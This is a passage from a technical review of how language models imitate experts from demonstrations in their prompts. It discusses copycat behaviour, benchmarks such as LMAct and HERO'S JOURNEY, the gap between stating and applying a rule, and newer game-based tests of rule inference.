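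A model that fails after a change in dynamics may still have inferred the rule for the original system. Success doesn't prove that a model inferred the goal, either. On the heavier trolley, a model that doubles the output of its remembered controller to allow for the mass pushes with +2 at (−1, 0), just as a model that inferred the goal would.

### Cues that follow from the expert's actions

An imitator can also learn a rule that fits every recorded step but is useless for control. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings that show the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light alone. On the road, the network never starts to brake, because the light stays off until the car brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard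 has to base its braking on pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

The most common cue of this sort is the previous action. The expert's push at (2, 0) is −4, and if software records the trolley a hundred times a second, the next recorded push is −3.88, so repeating the last push predicts the next one well. A model that relied on this cue would never start a trolley that was standing still with the motor off. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

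De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in Mountain Car, a hopping robot and several Atari games. The trained policies still predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never performed well. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce earlier driving results, in which a network that also saw the car's past path predicted the recordings better than one that didn't, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

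Researchers disagree about the diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that some instead blame covariate shift, in which the model drifts into situations the demonstrations don't cover. This drift also makes errors compound. The paper treats the problem as unsolved under either diagnosis. More data doesn't always help, because in some set-ups copying an input exactly solves the imitation problem.

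These results are about trained networks, but the usual prompt format puts a model in the same position because the prompt includes the last action. Accurate prediction of an expert's next action is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the expert's rule. A better test changes only the suspected cue. An experimenter could put the trolley at (1, 0) and edit the record to show a previous push of +5. The rule still gives −2, whereas a copycat would answer with something near +5. An experimenter could also choose the starting state so that the cue and the real cause are no longer correlated, as *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) does with CartPole.

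### Taking its own actions as evidence

Once a test episode is under way, the prompt contains the model's own actions next to the expert's, often in the same format. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead a model that predicts sequences perfectly. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. In the training records, an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. The model doesn't know, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain of finding the prize, although the chance is still one in two.

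The correct calculation leaves out one factor. If θ is the unknown fact, a the action and o what happens next, a model that is watching an expert should use

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

When the model itself chose the action without access to θ, the term P(a | θ) must be dropped, because the choice carries no information about θ. Ortega and colleagues say that a model can learn only from the effects of its actions.

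Suppose the trolley demonstrations include both kinds of motor, unlabeled, and the two are equally likely in the test. The expert gets the direction right 95% of the time. At (−1, 0) the model guesses +2, and a sensor that is right 80% of the time reports that the trolley moved left. The correct probability that the motor is normal is 20%. A model that counts its own guess as an expert's action gets odds of 0.95 × 0.2 to 0.05 × 0.8 in favor of a normal motor, or a probability of about 83%, and keeps pushing the wrong way.

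The problem disappears if the observations reveal the unknown fact, such as through a label on the motor. It also doesn't have to outweigh the benefit of showing models their earlier actions, which Ruoss and colleagues found mostly improved results. But a bad episode can begin with one unlucky guess, so an experimenter should score the first action separately. To measure how much the model's own history contributed, the experimenter can rerun the test from the same later state with an expert's actions in the record instead of the model's.

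### Other reasons for a high or low score

Perception errors can look just like copying. A model that overlooks the minus sign in x = −1 will push with −2, the same answer a model that copies would give. A robot's model may follow the right rule but misjudge where the mug is. Asking the model to report the state before it acts helps catch such errors, and so does giving it coordinates instead of images.

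Execution can fail after a correct decision. The planning software may find no path to the position the model chose, or the model may lose track of a long procedure. Zheng and colleagues therefore also have models just state the answer. Execution also sometimes succeeds after a poor decision, because a gripper that tolerates errors can pick up an object from a badly chosen position.

Adding demonstrations also lengthens the prompt. A longer prompt can lower a score by making the relevant lines harder to find, which might hide a benefit from the extra information. An experimenter can equalise the lengths by padding the shorter prompts with unrelated recordings, although a model that copies may then imitate the padding.

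Output format can affect a score more than anything else does, as with GPT-4o's zero on ALFWorld. Some benchmarks replace invalid commands with random ones, but if the trolley had only two buttons, half of those replacements would be right by chance. Experimenters should report how many answers were invalid and score the valid ones separately.

Chance matters most in small studies. With 20 episodes, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points, so a ten-point gain from demonstrations could easily be due to chance. On the trolley, a model that guesses the direction at random has a one-in-four chance of matching the rule learner with both motors at a single position, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so at five positions.

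## Replaying an episode versus acting in a new one

A model can repeat an expert's moves from an episode in its prompt without knowing any rule, but repeating them may not be enough in an episode that starts differently. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models on repeating an episode and on acting in a new one. Most models repeated episodes well, but in new episodes they usually did about as well with a few demonstrations as with many.

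### Six tasks and eight models

In tic-tac-toe, the opponent moves at random. Games start from partly filled boards, so even perfect play wins only 85% of them and draws the rest. In chess, the opponent is the program Stockfish at its weakest setting, and the demonstrations show Stockfish playing at full strength as the expert. The crosswords are seven-by-seven grids with easy clues and about ten words each. Phoenix is an Atari shooting game, and each test covers only roughly the first six seconds. The last two tasks are the walled grid and the simulated cheetah.

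Some tasks came in several formats. A chess position, for example, could appear as a board drawn in characters, a one-line code, a list of the moves so far or a picture.

All eight models date from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, three versions of Gemini, and OpenAI's o1-mini, o1-preview and o1, which reason at length before they answer. The number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt, out of a possible 512, depended on the model and the task. The Gemini models received prompts of up to a million tokens, while GPT-4o and o1 had room for only one episode of Phoenix. The researchers tested Claude with a single demonstration because Anthropic capped their monthly use.

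Each score is an average over 100 test episodes, none of which starts the same way as an episode in the prompt. Before varying the number of demonstrations, the researchers used one demonstration to choose the best settings for each model and task, such as whether to list the legal moves and whether to ask for written reasoning.

### The same episode again

In the replay control, the prompt contains one demonstration, and the model is tested on the same episode. A wrong action doesn't affect later steps, because the software always continues with the expert's action and the observation that followed it (teacher forcing). The score is the share of steps at which the model's action matches the expert's.

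Ruoss and colleagues report that every model except o1-mini did well on all tasks, but their detailed results include a few more exceptions. o1-preview had serious trouble replaying the cheetah episode, Gemini 1.5 Flash failed completely on pictures of tic-tac-toe, and most models made mistakes on the last few chess moves when the position was given as a list of moves.

In new cheetah episodes, o1-preview scored 4.1 at best with one demonstration, compared with 37.4 for the expert. This low score is weak evidence about whether o1-preview can infer how the expert runs, because it couldn't reliably repeat six numbers from its prompt.

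o1-mini failed completely at replaying crosswords, yet it scored about 5 on new ones, where a full solution is worth about 10. It must have relied on its vocabulary, because the demonstrations rarely contain the answers to new clues. Its replay failure may not even show that it can't copy. The expert fills in the words in random order, so a model that solves the clues itself will often give a correct word at the wrong step.

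Ruoss and colleagues also point out that a model could pass the control while ignoring the observations, by counting the steps so far and repeating the demonstrated action from the same step. Gemini 1.5 Flash probably didn't do this in tic-tac-toe, since it could replay the game from text but not from pictures.

Models also replay episodes when nobody wants them to. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) measured how often a model's output matched an earlier attempt at the same task. 16.3% of outputs happened to match one when the prompt contained only the task description, and 34.3% matched when the prompt included the attempts. The model didn't favour good attempts. Matches with the lowest-scoring attempt rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, while matches with the highest-scoring one rose from 1.1% to 1.8%. The prompt didn't include the scores, so the model wasn't told directly which attempts were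 bad. Even with the attempts in the prompt, about two-thirds of outputs matched none of the attempts.

### A new episode

Average scores from Ruoss and colleagues (in tic-tac-toe and chess, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1):

| Task | Expert or maximum | Best model with one demonstration | Effect of more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, text | 0.85 | 0.83 (o1) | o1-mini and o1-preview reach expert level at 256 |
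| Chess | 1 | −0.63 (GPT-4o) | Little |
| Crosswords | About 10 | 9.8 (o1-preview) | Little for most models; o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash get worse |
| Phoenix | 460 | 43 (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | None for the Gemini models |
| Grid, coordinates | 1 | 1.00 (o1 and others) | Gemini models improve |
| Grid, drawn in characters | 1 | 1.00 (o1 and Claude) | Most models get worse |
| Cheetah | 37.4 | 18.0 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Most models get worse after one or two |

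The flat results don't all count against rule inference. In crosswords, the demonstrations can teach the format but not the answers to new clues, so any model should level off quickly. In chess, the demonstrations contain Stockfish's moves but not the search through possible continuations that produced them, and probably no learner could recover that search from the moves alone. Copying doesn't help for long either, because the test games start from other openings. The models could replay a recorded Stockfish game move by move, but they lost most new games to a very weak opponent.

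In Phoenix, by contrast, the models kept repeating their last action, much like the copycat agents in trained imitation. Holding down the fire button releases only one shot, so no model beat a player that pressed buttons at random. Without demonstrations, Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated one action through almost the whole game in more than 60% of episodes.

In tic-tac-toe, o1-mini and o1-preview improved with more demonstrations. They scored 0.45 and 0.36 with one, and played as well as the expert with 256. But tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 positions, or 765 if rotations and reflections count as the same. A model that copies could therefore find the current position, or a rotated or reflected version of it, in many of the 256 games. The study compares the models with random play and the expert, but not with a program that only copies. A strong model can also play well from prior knowledge, since o1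 scored 0.83 after a single game, which can't have taught it much.

On a grid with no obstacles, a shortest path never needs more than two of the four directions, so one demonstration leaves at least two commands unseen. With random starting positions, eight demonstrations have about a 97% chance of including all four. Once all four have appeared, a learner that has inferred the rule "move closer to the target" gains little from more examples, but one that copies continues to gain, because the target can be in any of 360 positions relative to the player and each new episode covers a few more of them.

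On coordinates, the Gemini models improved steadily, even over very long prompts. This fits copying somewhat better than rule inference, although a learner unsure of the rule would also benefit from repeated evidence.

In the cheetah task, one demonstration helped every model except o1-mini. The models learned more from it than the action format. Even without demonstrations, they could see valid actions in the record of the current episode, because the software replaced invalid actions with random valid ones.

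Asking for a brief explanation before each action nearly eliminated this ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 18.0 to 1.3 and GPT-4o from 11.0 to 0.7. But in tic-tac-toe, Claude improved from 0.14 to 0.34 when it reasoned first. Gemini and GPT-4o evidently didn't control the cheetah by putting a rule into words and applying it. They may have continued a numerical pattern, either by copying or by using a rule they couldn't state.

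### When more demonstrations make things worse

Ruoss and colleagues call the declines on the cheetah and the drawn grid "in-context interference". Under all three explanations, extra demonstrations should either help or make no difference, so none of them predicts a decline. The most likely cause is that the models used long prompts badly.

The researchers checked whether the models were simply producing more illegal actions. The models mostly chose legal but worse ones. o1-preview was an exception. On grid coordinates, it had a near-perfect score with one demonstration, but almost all its moves were illegal with two or more. It could clearly move towards a target, so the cause may have been the limit of 8,192 tokens that the researchers set for its reasoning and answer. If it ran out of tokens, it returned nothing, which counted as an illegal move. The o1 models already needed between 4,096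 and 8,192 tokens with one demonstration.

*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes earlier work by Coleman and colleagues that uses the same term. They asked Vicuna-13B, a small model, questions about short stories. It answered all of them correctly when each story had its own prompt, but only about 75% when eight stories shared one. Summarising the earlier stories didn't help, while removing the older ones kept performance stable. The task had no expert's rule to infer, so extra material can lower a score for reasons unrelated to rule inference.

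### Why the gap is hard to interpret

The replay results rule out the simplest explanation for the flat scores, that the models can't parse the prompt or write a valid action. They don't show whether the models fail to infer the expert's rule or fail to use a very long prompt. Ruoss and colleagues raise both possibilities without choosing between them. They also describe their scores as a lower bound, because small changes to the prompt might improve them.

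The replay test reuses an episode from the prompt, and it also differs from the main test in using only one demonstration, which keeps the prompt short. A more informative control would place the test episode among 255 others. A model that could still replay it would at least be able to find the relevant lines in a long prompt. If the model failed, its poor scores with 256 demonstrations would be weak evidence about whether it can infer the rule.

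Replay also keeps the model's mistakes from affecting later steps. A model that matches the expert on 98% of steps scores well under teacher forcing, but it has only a 13% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and in a new episode such errors compound. Researchers could remove this difference by applying teacher forcing to new episodes too, showing the model the expert's record up to some step and asking for the next action. They would have to accept any good action, since the grid often has several equally short paths.

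### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of *LMAct* with models from 2025 or 2026. *ICLWorld* (2026) uses a similar design for computer and robot tasks. It tests an agent in the demonstrated situation, in a new instance of the task, and in another environment with the same goal and rule. Each task has three versions, whose rules require different behaviour in the same situation. An agent that follows its default behaviour regardless of the demonstrations can pass at most one version, so this is a better test of whether the agent relies on prior knowledge than chess or tic-tac-toe.

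Robot experiments with GPT-6 Astra use far fewer demonstrations, and their results are mixed. In *RoboICL*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm on putting a peg in a hole, folding a towel and building a bridge. The arm's average progress score was 14 out of 100 without demonstrations, 63 with one and 79 with three. Each task had only five trials per condition, but the gains are large. Three demonstrations also beat none on two simulated tasks, although scores dipped from one demonstration to two.

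The benefit of a single demonstration varies widely between tasks. Liu and colleagues found that, in simulation, a demonstration raised the score for building a tower from 16 to 100 but lowered the score for sorting objects from 100 to 71. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), a demonstration raised Astra's success rate at placing a picture frame from 1 in 20 to 13 in 20 but left its rate at installing a gear unchanged at 3 in 20. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) found no overall gain across 34 tasks, but couldn't separate the value of the demonstration from the effects of its format and length.

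Liu and colleagues also show that a demonstration can take up prompt space needed for other useful information. Their prompts had room for 24 short segments of recorded action, shared between the demonstration and the robot's own attempt so far. On four tasks, the average score was 57.5 with 8 segments from the demonstration, about 80 with 12 or 16, and 60.75 with 22, which left only two for the robot's own attempt. A lack of space can't explain the declines in *LMAct*, where the full record of the current episode stayed in the prompt.

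Newer models still have trouble with long prompts. In *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how much of its own history a model kept while solving visual puzzles and moving a simulated robot arm. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models generally did best with about four turns and worse with the full history. A longer history did help in some cases, such as Gemini in a maze.

Studies of ordinary questions, where the model doesn't act, point the same way:

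- *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) compared 8 examples with 250 to 400 on three sets of maths and science questions. Scores went from 86.3%, 94.5% and 57.1% to 82.3%, 95.1% and 56.7%. The paper suggests that the model already knew enough to answer most of the questions.
- *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) used a paraphrase of the test problem as the example in one prompt, which is close to a replay. As the researchers lengthened the prompt with more good material, accuracy first rose, then fell below that of the short prompt and even below that of a prompt with no examples.

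In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), more demonstrations raised scores on abstract puzzles, web tasks and legal moves in the board game Othello. The demonstrations came from other puzzles, websites and board positions, so the models can't have succeeded just by copying whole answers. They could have learned a general procedure from the examples, or the examples could have prompted them to use one they already had.

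Showing less of each demonstration may avoid the problem. In the AppWorld experiments of Gupta and colleagues, each additional full episode added about 100,000 tokens to a task. Short, relevant excerpts, chosen again at each step, also improved performance but added almost no tokens.

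## Finding hidden rules from demonstrations in text games

Recorded chess games are a poor test of rule inference because they don't reveal how Stockfish picks its moves. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) is a fairer test because the experimenters know its rules and the demonstrations reveal them. Zheng and colleagues also calculated how well a player could do by copying alone.

### The game

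The player has to defeat a guardian, which normally takes four actions: go to the shop, buy a weapon, go to the guardian and defeat it. Only one kind of weapon works. The game lists each guardian's class (such as ranger or captain) and role (such as prophet or berserker), but not how these determine the weapon. According to the prompt, the stated rules may be incomplete and the player must infer the rest from the demonstrations.

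The demonstrations show successful episodes against guardians with other combinations of class and role. The prompt also contains four distractor episodes, in which the guardians have different attributes and the weapons follow no pattern. The player therefore has to work out which episodes matter.

In the four attribute tasks, the hidden rule determines the weapon. In the four procedural tasks, it determines an extra step (performing a ritual or drinking a potion) and usually whether that step comes before or after buying the weapon. The rules take the same four forms in both groups:

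| Rule form | Attribute task | Procedural task |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Class and role each add to the weapon's size. Ranger (2) and berserker (1) need size 3. | Class and role each add to the number of rituals. Ranger (1) and berserker (1) need two. |
| Compositional | Class sets the size and role sets the colour. A ranger berserker needs a colossal grey weapon. | Class sets the step and role sets its timing. A ranger berserker needs a ritual after buying. |
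| Conditional | Class decides what the role controls. For a ranger, "berserker" sets the size to short, and the colour is always crimson. For a captain, it sets the colour to crimson, and the size is always long. | For a ranger, "berserker" sets the step to a potion, always before buying. For a captain, it sets the timing to after buying, and the step is always a potion. |
| Override | Class sets the size, but a chirurgeon always needs a great weapon. | Class sets the step and timing, but a chirurgeon always needs a potion after buying. |

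Zheng and colleagues made 20 versions of each task, with different names and different selections of demonstrations. They also compared ordinary names with invented ones such as "krev_A". GPT-5.4-mini did equally well with both, and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better with invented names on the attribute tasks. This makes sense because the rules are arbitrary. For example, a large guardian may need a small weapon, so what a model has read about swords and dragons doesn't help. The game therefore mainly distinguishes copying from rule inference.

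### When the demonstrations reveal the rule

Suppose the rule is compositional and the demonstrations show only two guardians. A ranger prophet needs a large red weapon, and a captain chirurgeon needs a short purple one. The two guardians have nothing in common, so the player can't tell whether "ranger" means large, means red, or means nothing because "prophet" determines both.

The game avoids this by showing six of the nine combinations, for example:

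| | Prophet | Berserker | Chirurgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | Colossal crimson | ? | Colossal purple |
| Merchant | Long crimson | Long grey | ? |
| Captain | ? | Standard grey | Standard purple |

The two rangers need weapons of the same size but different colours, so the role must control the colour. The two prophets need weapons of the same colour but different sizes, so the class must control the size. A ranger berserker therefore needs a colossal grey weapon, because the other rangers need colossal weapons and the other berserkers need grey ones.

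Zheng and colleagues guarantee that such comparisons are possible by requiring the demonstrations to form a connected network. If each class and role is a point, and each demonstrated combination is a line between two points, there must be a path along the lines from any point to any other. The six combinations above meet this requirement, but the two guardians in the earlier example form two separate pieces.

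No demonstration contains a colossal grey weapon, so copying a whole weapon from an episode always fails. A player could take "colossal" from one episode and "grey" from another, but knowing which word to take from which episode amounts to knowing the rule.

### Scoring speed, the stated rule and copying

A player who buys the wrong weapon can go back for another, so even a player without a clue can succeed eventually. Zheng and colleagues therefore score how quickly the player succeeds. If there are n options and the player succeeds on attempt t, the efficiency is

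(n/t − 1) / (n − 1).

Efficiency is 1 for success on the first attempt and 0 for success on the last. The compositional attribute task has nine possible weapons, so success on the third attempt gives (9/3 − 1) / (9 − 1) = 0.25. The final score is the average efficiency of the successful episodes multiplied by the success rate.

Zheng and colleagues describe an efficiency score of 0 as the result of trying every option. A player who tries the options in random order scores higher on average, 0.23 with nine options and 0.42 with three, because they sometimes get lucky early. A model's efficiency is evidence of more than guessing only if it beats these averages.

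In a separate test, the model sees the same demonstrations and has to describe the rule. Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, compares the description with the true rule and gives it 0, 1 (partly right) or 2 points. Two people also rated 99 of the descriptions, and Qwen3.5-27B's ratings agreed with theirs about as well as their ratings agreed with each other. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

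The copying baseline is the chance of success for a player who picks at random among the different weapons or steps in the demonstrations. For example, the chance is 25% if the right weapon is one of four in the demonstrations, and zero if it isn't among them.

### How models and people did

Zheng and colleagues tested six models, of which GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini did best. Seven people played one version of each task. The "random order" column comes from the efficiency formula.

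| Task | Random order, efficiency | GPT-OSS-120B, efficiency | GPT-OSS-120B, stated rule | GPT-5.4-mini, efficiency | GPT-5.4-mini, stated rule | People, efficiency | People, stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute, additive | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attribute, compositional | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Attribute, conditional | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
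| Attribute, override | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Procedural, additive | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Procedural, compositional | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Procedural, conditional | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Procedural, override | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

On average, people beat the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, by 13 percentage points on efficiency and by 30 on stating the rule. The whole efficiency gap comes from the procedural tasks; on the attribute tasks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.71, GPT-5.4-mini 0.69 and people 0.68. The paper's claim that humans "consistently outperform all models" is true of the overall averages but not of every task.

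The compositional attribute task gives the best evidence of rule inference. Both GPT models scored above 0.9 on this task, where copying a whole weapon never works and guessing in random order averages 0.23. On the conditional attribute task, they scored only slightly better than random-order guessing.

On most procedural tasks, the two models did no better than trying options in random order, and sometimes much worse. A score of 0.03 or 0.12 on the compositional version means the model usually didn't work through the four options. It may have left out the extra step or repeated the same mistake. No demonstration of this task shows the right combination of step and timing. The other four models scored 0.01 or less.

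The human averages are rough because, with seven people, one player can change a task's average by up to 14 points. People also lost efficiency for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as mistyping a name, going to the wrong place or trying things out.

The setup also handicapped the models by limiting each response to 512 tokens and telling them to write the action before their reasoning. The six models, which also included Gemini 3.1 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-27B and Olmo 3.1 32B, are all small or mid-sized by the standards of late 2026. Their failures show little about what the strongest models can infer.

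### Adding demonstrations until the rule is clear

Zheng and colleagues also varied how many demonstrations the two GPT models received. The prompt contained 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 or 2 times the number of demonstrations that identifies the rule. With no demonstrations, the models saw only the distractors.

On most tasks, efficiency rose until the demonstrations were sufficient. On four of the eight tasks, including the compositional attribute task, it then clearly levelled off, and doubling the number of demonstrations didn't help. Copying can produce the same pattern, but not on the compositional attribute task, where the copying baseline scores zero with any number of demonstrations.

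On the conditional attribute task, the models' efficiency peaked before the set of demonstrations was complete, then fell. The copying baseline rises and falls in the same way. The full set of eight demonstrations includes all six possible weapons, so a random pick among them is right one time in six. A smaller set might include only three weapons, and if the right one is among them, a random pick is right one time in three. Extra demonstrations therefore hurt a player that picks at random from the weapons it has seen, but they should help a player working out the rule. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' performance on this task most likely comes from copying.

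The shapes of the two curves are more informative than their heights, because the copying baseline allows one guess while the efficiency score gives partial credit for later attempts.

### Naming the answer and acting it out

A model may know which weapon to buy and still fail to carry out the episode. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B to name the right weapon or extra step without playing. They then subtracted the efficiency score from the share of correct answers. A positive gap suggests that the model does not fully apply what it knows when it has to act.

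| Model | Gap on attribute tasks | Gap on procedural tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.10 | +0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.20 | −0.11 |

The attribute results are good evidence of a loss in execution. Partial credit for later attempts should make the efficiency score higher than the share of correct first answers, but it was lower for both models.

The procedural results are harder to interpret because the direct question tells the model that some guardians require an extra step and asks which one, while the prompt for playing only warns that the rules may be incomplete. That hint could explain part of GPT-5.4-mini's gap of 0.27. Qwen's negative gap doesn't show that playing helped it reason, because the game allows retries, and these alone would give a model that guessed at random an average gap of about −0.10 on these tasks.

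Other researchers call this kind of failure the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) attributes the observation partly to Ruoss and colleagues' work on *LMAct* and measures the gap more directly. Gemma 2 27B first uses a standard formula to calculate a value for each available action, then chooses one. The researchers check the calculation and the choice separately, so they can distinguish calculation errors from cases where the model calculates correctly but chooses an action other than the one its calculation favors.

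### Whether using a rule requires stating it

Across all models and tasks in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, efficiency and the score for stating the rule had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. The models' correlation was 0.72 on the attribute tasks but only 0.36 on the procedural ones, where it could be due to chance. These figures don't prove that models act on the rules they state, because stronger models would tend to do better on both measures, and so would any model on a simpler task.

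On the override attribute task, Gemini 3.1 Flash had an efficiency of 0.60 but scored zero for stating the rule. It may have been copying rather than following a rule it couldn't put into words. In half of the tests, the player can succeed immediately by copying the weapon from another guardian of the same class. A player who always tried this first and guessed at random when it failed would average an efficiency of about 0.57.

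GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern on the compositional procedural task, where it scored 0.42 for stating the rule and 0.03 for efficiency. It often described at least part of the rule but almost never used it.

The scores for stating procedural rules may also be too low. In the only prompt Zheng and colleagues print for this test, they ask which item each guardian needs. If they used that prompt for the procedural tasks, it directed the models to the weapon instead of the extra step.

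On the number puzzles in *MIRAGE*, GPT-4o also gave the right answer more often than the right rule. Lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation, because its answers depended heavily on the examples. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the model three examples and changing one at random so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50% to 13% on rules and from 66% to 15% on answers.

This result also counts against the simplest kind of copying, in which a model uses only the nearest example. Such a model would be affected about one time in three, when the changed example was the nearest. Its accuracy would fall by roughly a third, not by three quarters. GPT-4o must have been using several examples, although contradictions between them may also have lowered its accuracy.

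GPT-4o did best on puzzles close to the examples, whereas a correct general rule would have worked on all of them. When it solved one puzzle with similar examples in the prompt, it also solved more than 90% of the puzzles nearest to that one, but only about half of the puzzles across the whole range.

Asking a model to state a rule before answering can make it less accurate. On *MIRAGE*'s list puzzles, GPT-4o was 76% accurate when it answered directly and 56% when it had to write down a rule first and apply it. But when it proposed five rules, tested each against the examples and revised the best one, it reached 79%. A wrong rule leads to wrong answers, and testing gives the model a chance to catch the error first.

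A similar method helped in *HERO'S JOURNEY*. When Qwen3.5-27B had to propose several rules and check them against every demonstration before acting, its efficiency on the compositional attribute task rose from 0.42 to 0.87. The model evidently could find the rule from the same demonstrations but usually didn't unless told to look for one. No method reliably improved performance on the procedural tasks. ReAct made no overall difference.

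Stating a rule is also a separate skill from using it. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested whether models that had learned to sort texts by a simple rule could describe that rule. GPT-3 completely failed to describe seven of ten rules, even after extra training on correct explanations. GPT-4 did much better. A model's failure to state a rule is therefore weak evidence that it isn't using one, at least for weaker models.

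Correct predictions are weak evidence that a model could state the rule. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), players build scenes from coloured blocks and predict whether each one obeys a hidden rule. One agent based on Qwen3.8-27B predicted 81% of its scenes correctly but found the rule in only 16% of games. People predicted 54% correctly and found the rule in 73% of games, though they played only six of the 28 games. Comparing prediction scores is partly unfair to people, because good experimenters choose scenes whose outcome is uncertain, while an agent that keeps testing obvious scenes will predict well but learn little about the rule.

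*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compares descriptions with actions in a game about competing sellers. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time and almost never carried one out. In one condition, GPT-5-mini did each 25.9% of the time, and the paper concludes that the gap between describing and acting closed. But its results table lists a gap of 14.8% for that condition. This could be because the model described some strategies that it didn't carry out and carried out others that it hadn't described. Equal rates don't show that its descriptions guided its actions.

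### Giving the model the rule

Testing a model after telling it the rule shows how much of its difficulty comes from finding the rule. Zheng and colleagues don't report such a test, so it is unclear how well their models would have carried out the procedural tasks if they had been told the rule.

*IDEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs this test on puzzles that the player solves by experimenting, without demonstrations. In the escape-room puzzles, the player must work out how the paintings in a gallery determine a door code. In the reactor puzzles, the player must build a target string of letters by combining shorter strings under a hidden rule. One such rule inserts the shorter string into the middle of the longer one, so AB and C make ACB.

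Success rates (%):

| Player | Escape room | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without the rule | 45 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to form and revise hypotheses | 51 | 27 |
| GPT-4o, with the rule | 91 | 30 |
| People, without the rule | 56 | 68 |

In the escape room, GPT-4o's main difficulty was finding the rule. In the reactor, it usually failed even when it had the rule, because it still had to plan a series of combinations and keep track of the letters.

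He et al. also compared how people and models revised their hypotheses. GPT-4o's first hypothesis was correct about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for people. But about 40% of people's revisions improved on their previous hypothesis, while fewer than 20% of the models' revisions did. The models often failed to detect that an observation contradicted their current hypothesis. A model that reads demonstrations has the same problem if it settles on a rule after the first few episodes and a later episode contradicts that rule.

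More recent models can apply simple rules much better. In Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues' *DiG-bench* (2026), players have to discover the rules and goal of each of 70 short text games. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games without help and 69 when the researchers briefly described the rules and goal. The description left out strategies and moves, so the model worked those out itself. Almost all of its difficulty was in discovering the rules.

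Rules can still be hard to apply when the situation is complicated. In *RuleTrek*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models the relevant rules along with case information scattered across many files. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, averaged 60%, with 86% on tax cases and 25% on problems with the database software PostgreSQL. Whether finding or applying a rule is harder therefore depends on the task, and a low score on a game doesn't show which step failed.

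### Stronger models in games with hidden rules

Published results on *HERO'S JOURNEY* don't seem to include the strongest models of late 2026. Later studies have tested stronger models on other games, in which the agent collects its own evidence. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) makes this distinction, describing *HERO'S JOURNEY* as passive rule learning because the player can't choose what the demonstrations show. An agent that can experiment may rule out a wrong hypothesis with a single test, so success in these other games doesn't prove that it would find the rule from demonstrations.

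Strong models do well when they can experiment. In *DiG-bench*, Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that writes its understanding of a game as a program, tests the program against what happens and corrects it. The agent solved all 21 games that Battleday and colleagues have made public.

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and other models on 20 new games, some with deliberately odd rules. In one, players get promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. Agents play each game five or ten times and can use what they learned in earlier episodes. On a scale where 100 is roughly the best possible result, Opus 5.5's best scores averaged 80 and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 76. The average person reached 44. The best person in each game averaged 84, but that person was the top player out of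 21 to 30, while the models' scores are averages over three runs.

In half of the games, the characters or objects change from one episode to the next while the rule stays the same. This separates players who have learned the rule from those who repeat what worked before. In one of these games, the player chooses dishes for a king. In one run, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the dish at the top of the menu, as a player would who copied an action without the reason for it. It described this policy in its notes and followed it even though the menu changed and the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position.

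Claude Opus 5 compared the dishes the king had accepted and rejected, worked out a condition involving five features, and used it to choose from new menus. It repeatedly got a perfect score. Neither copying nor prior knowledge can explain these scores, since the dishes were new and the king's tastes were arbitrary.

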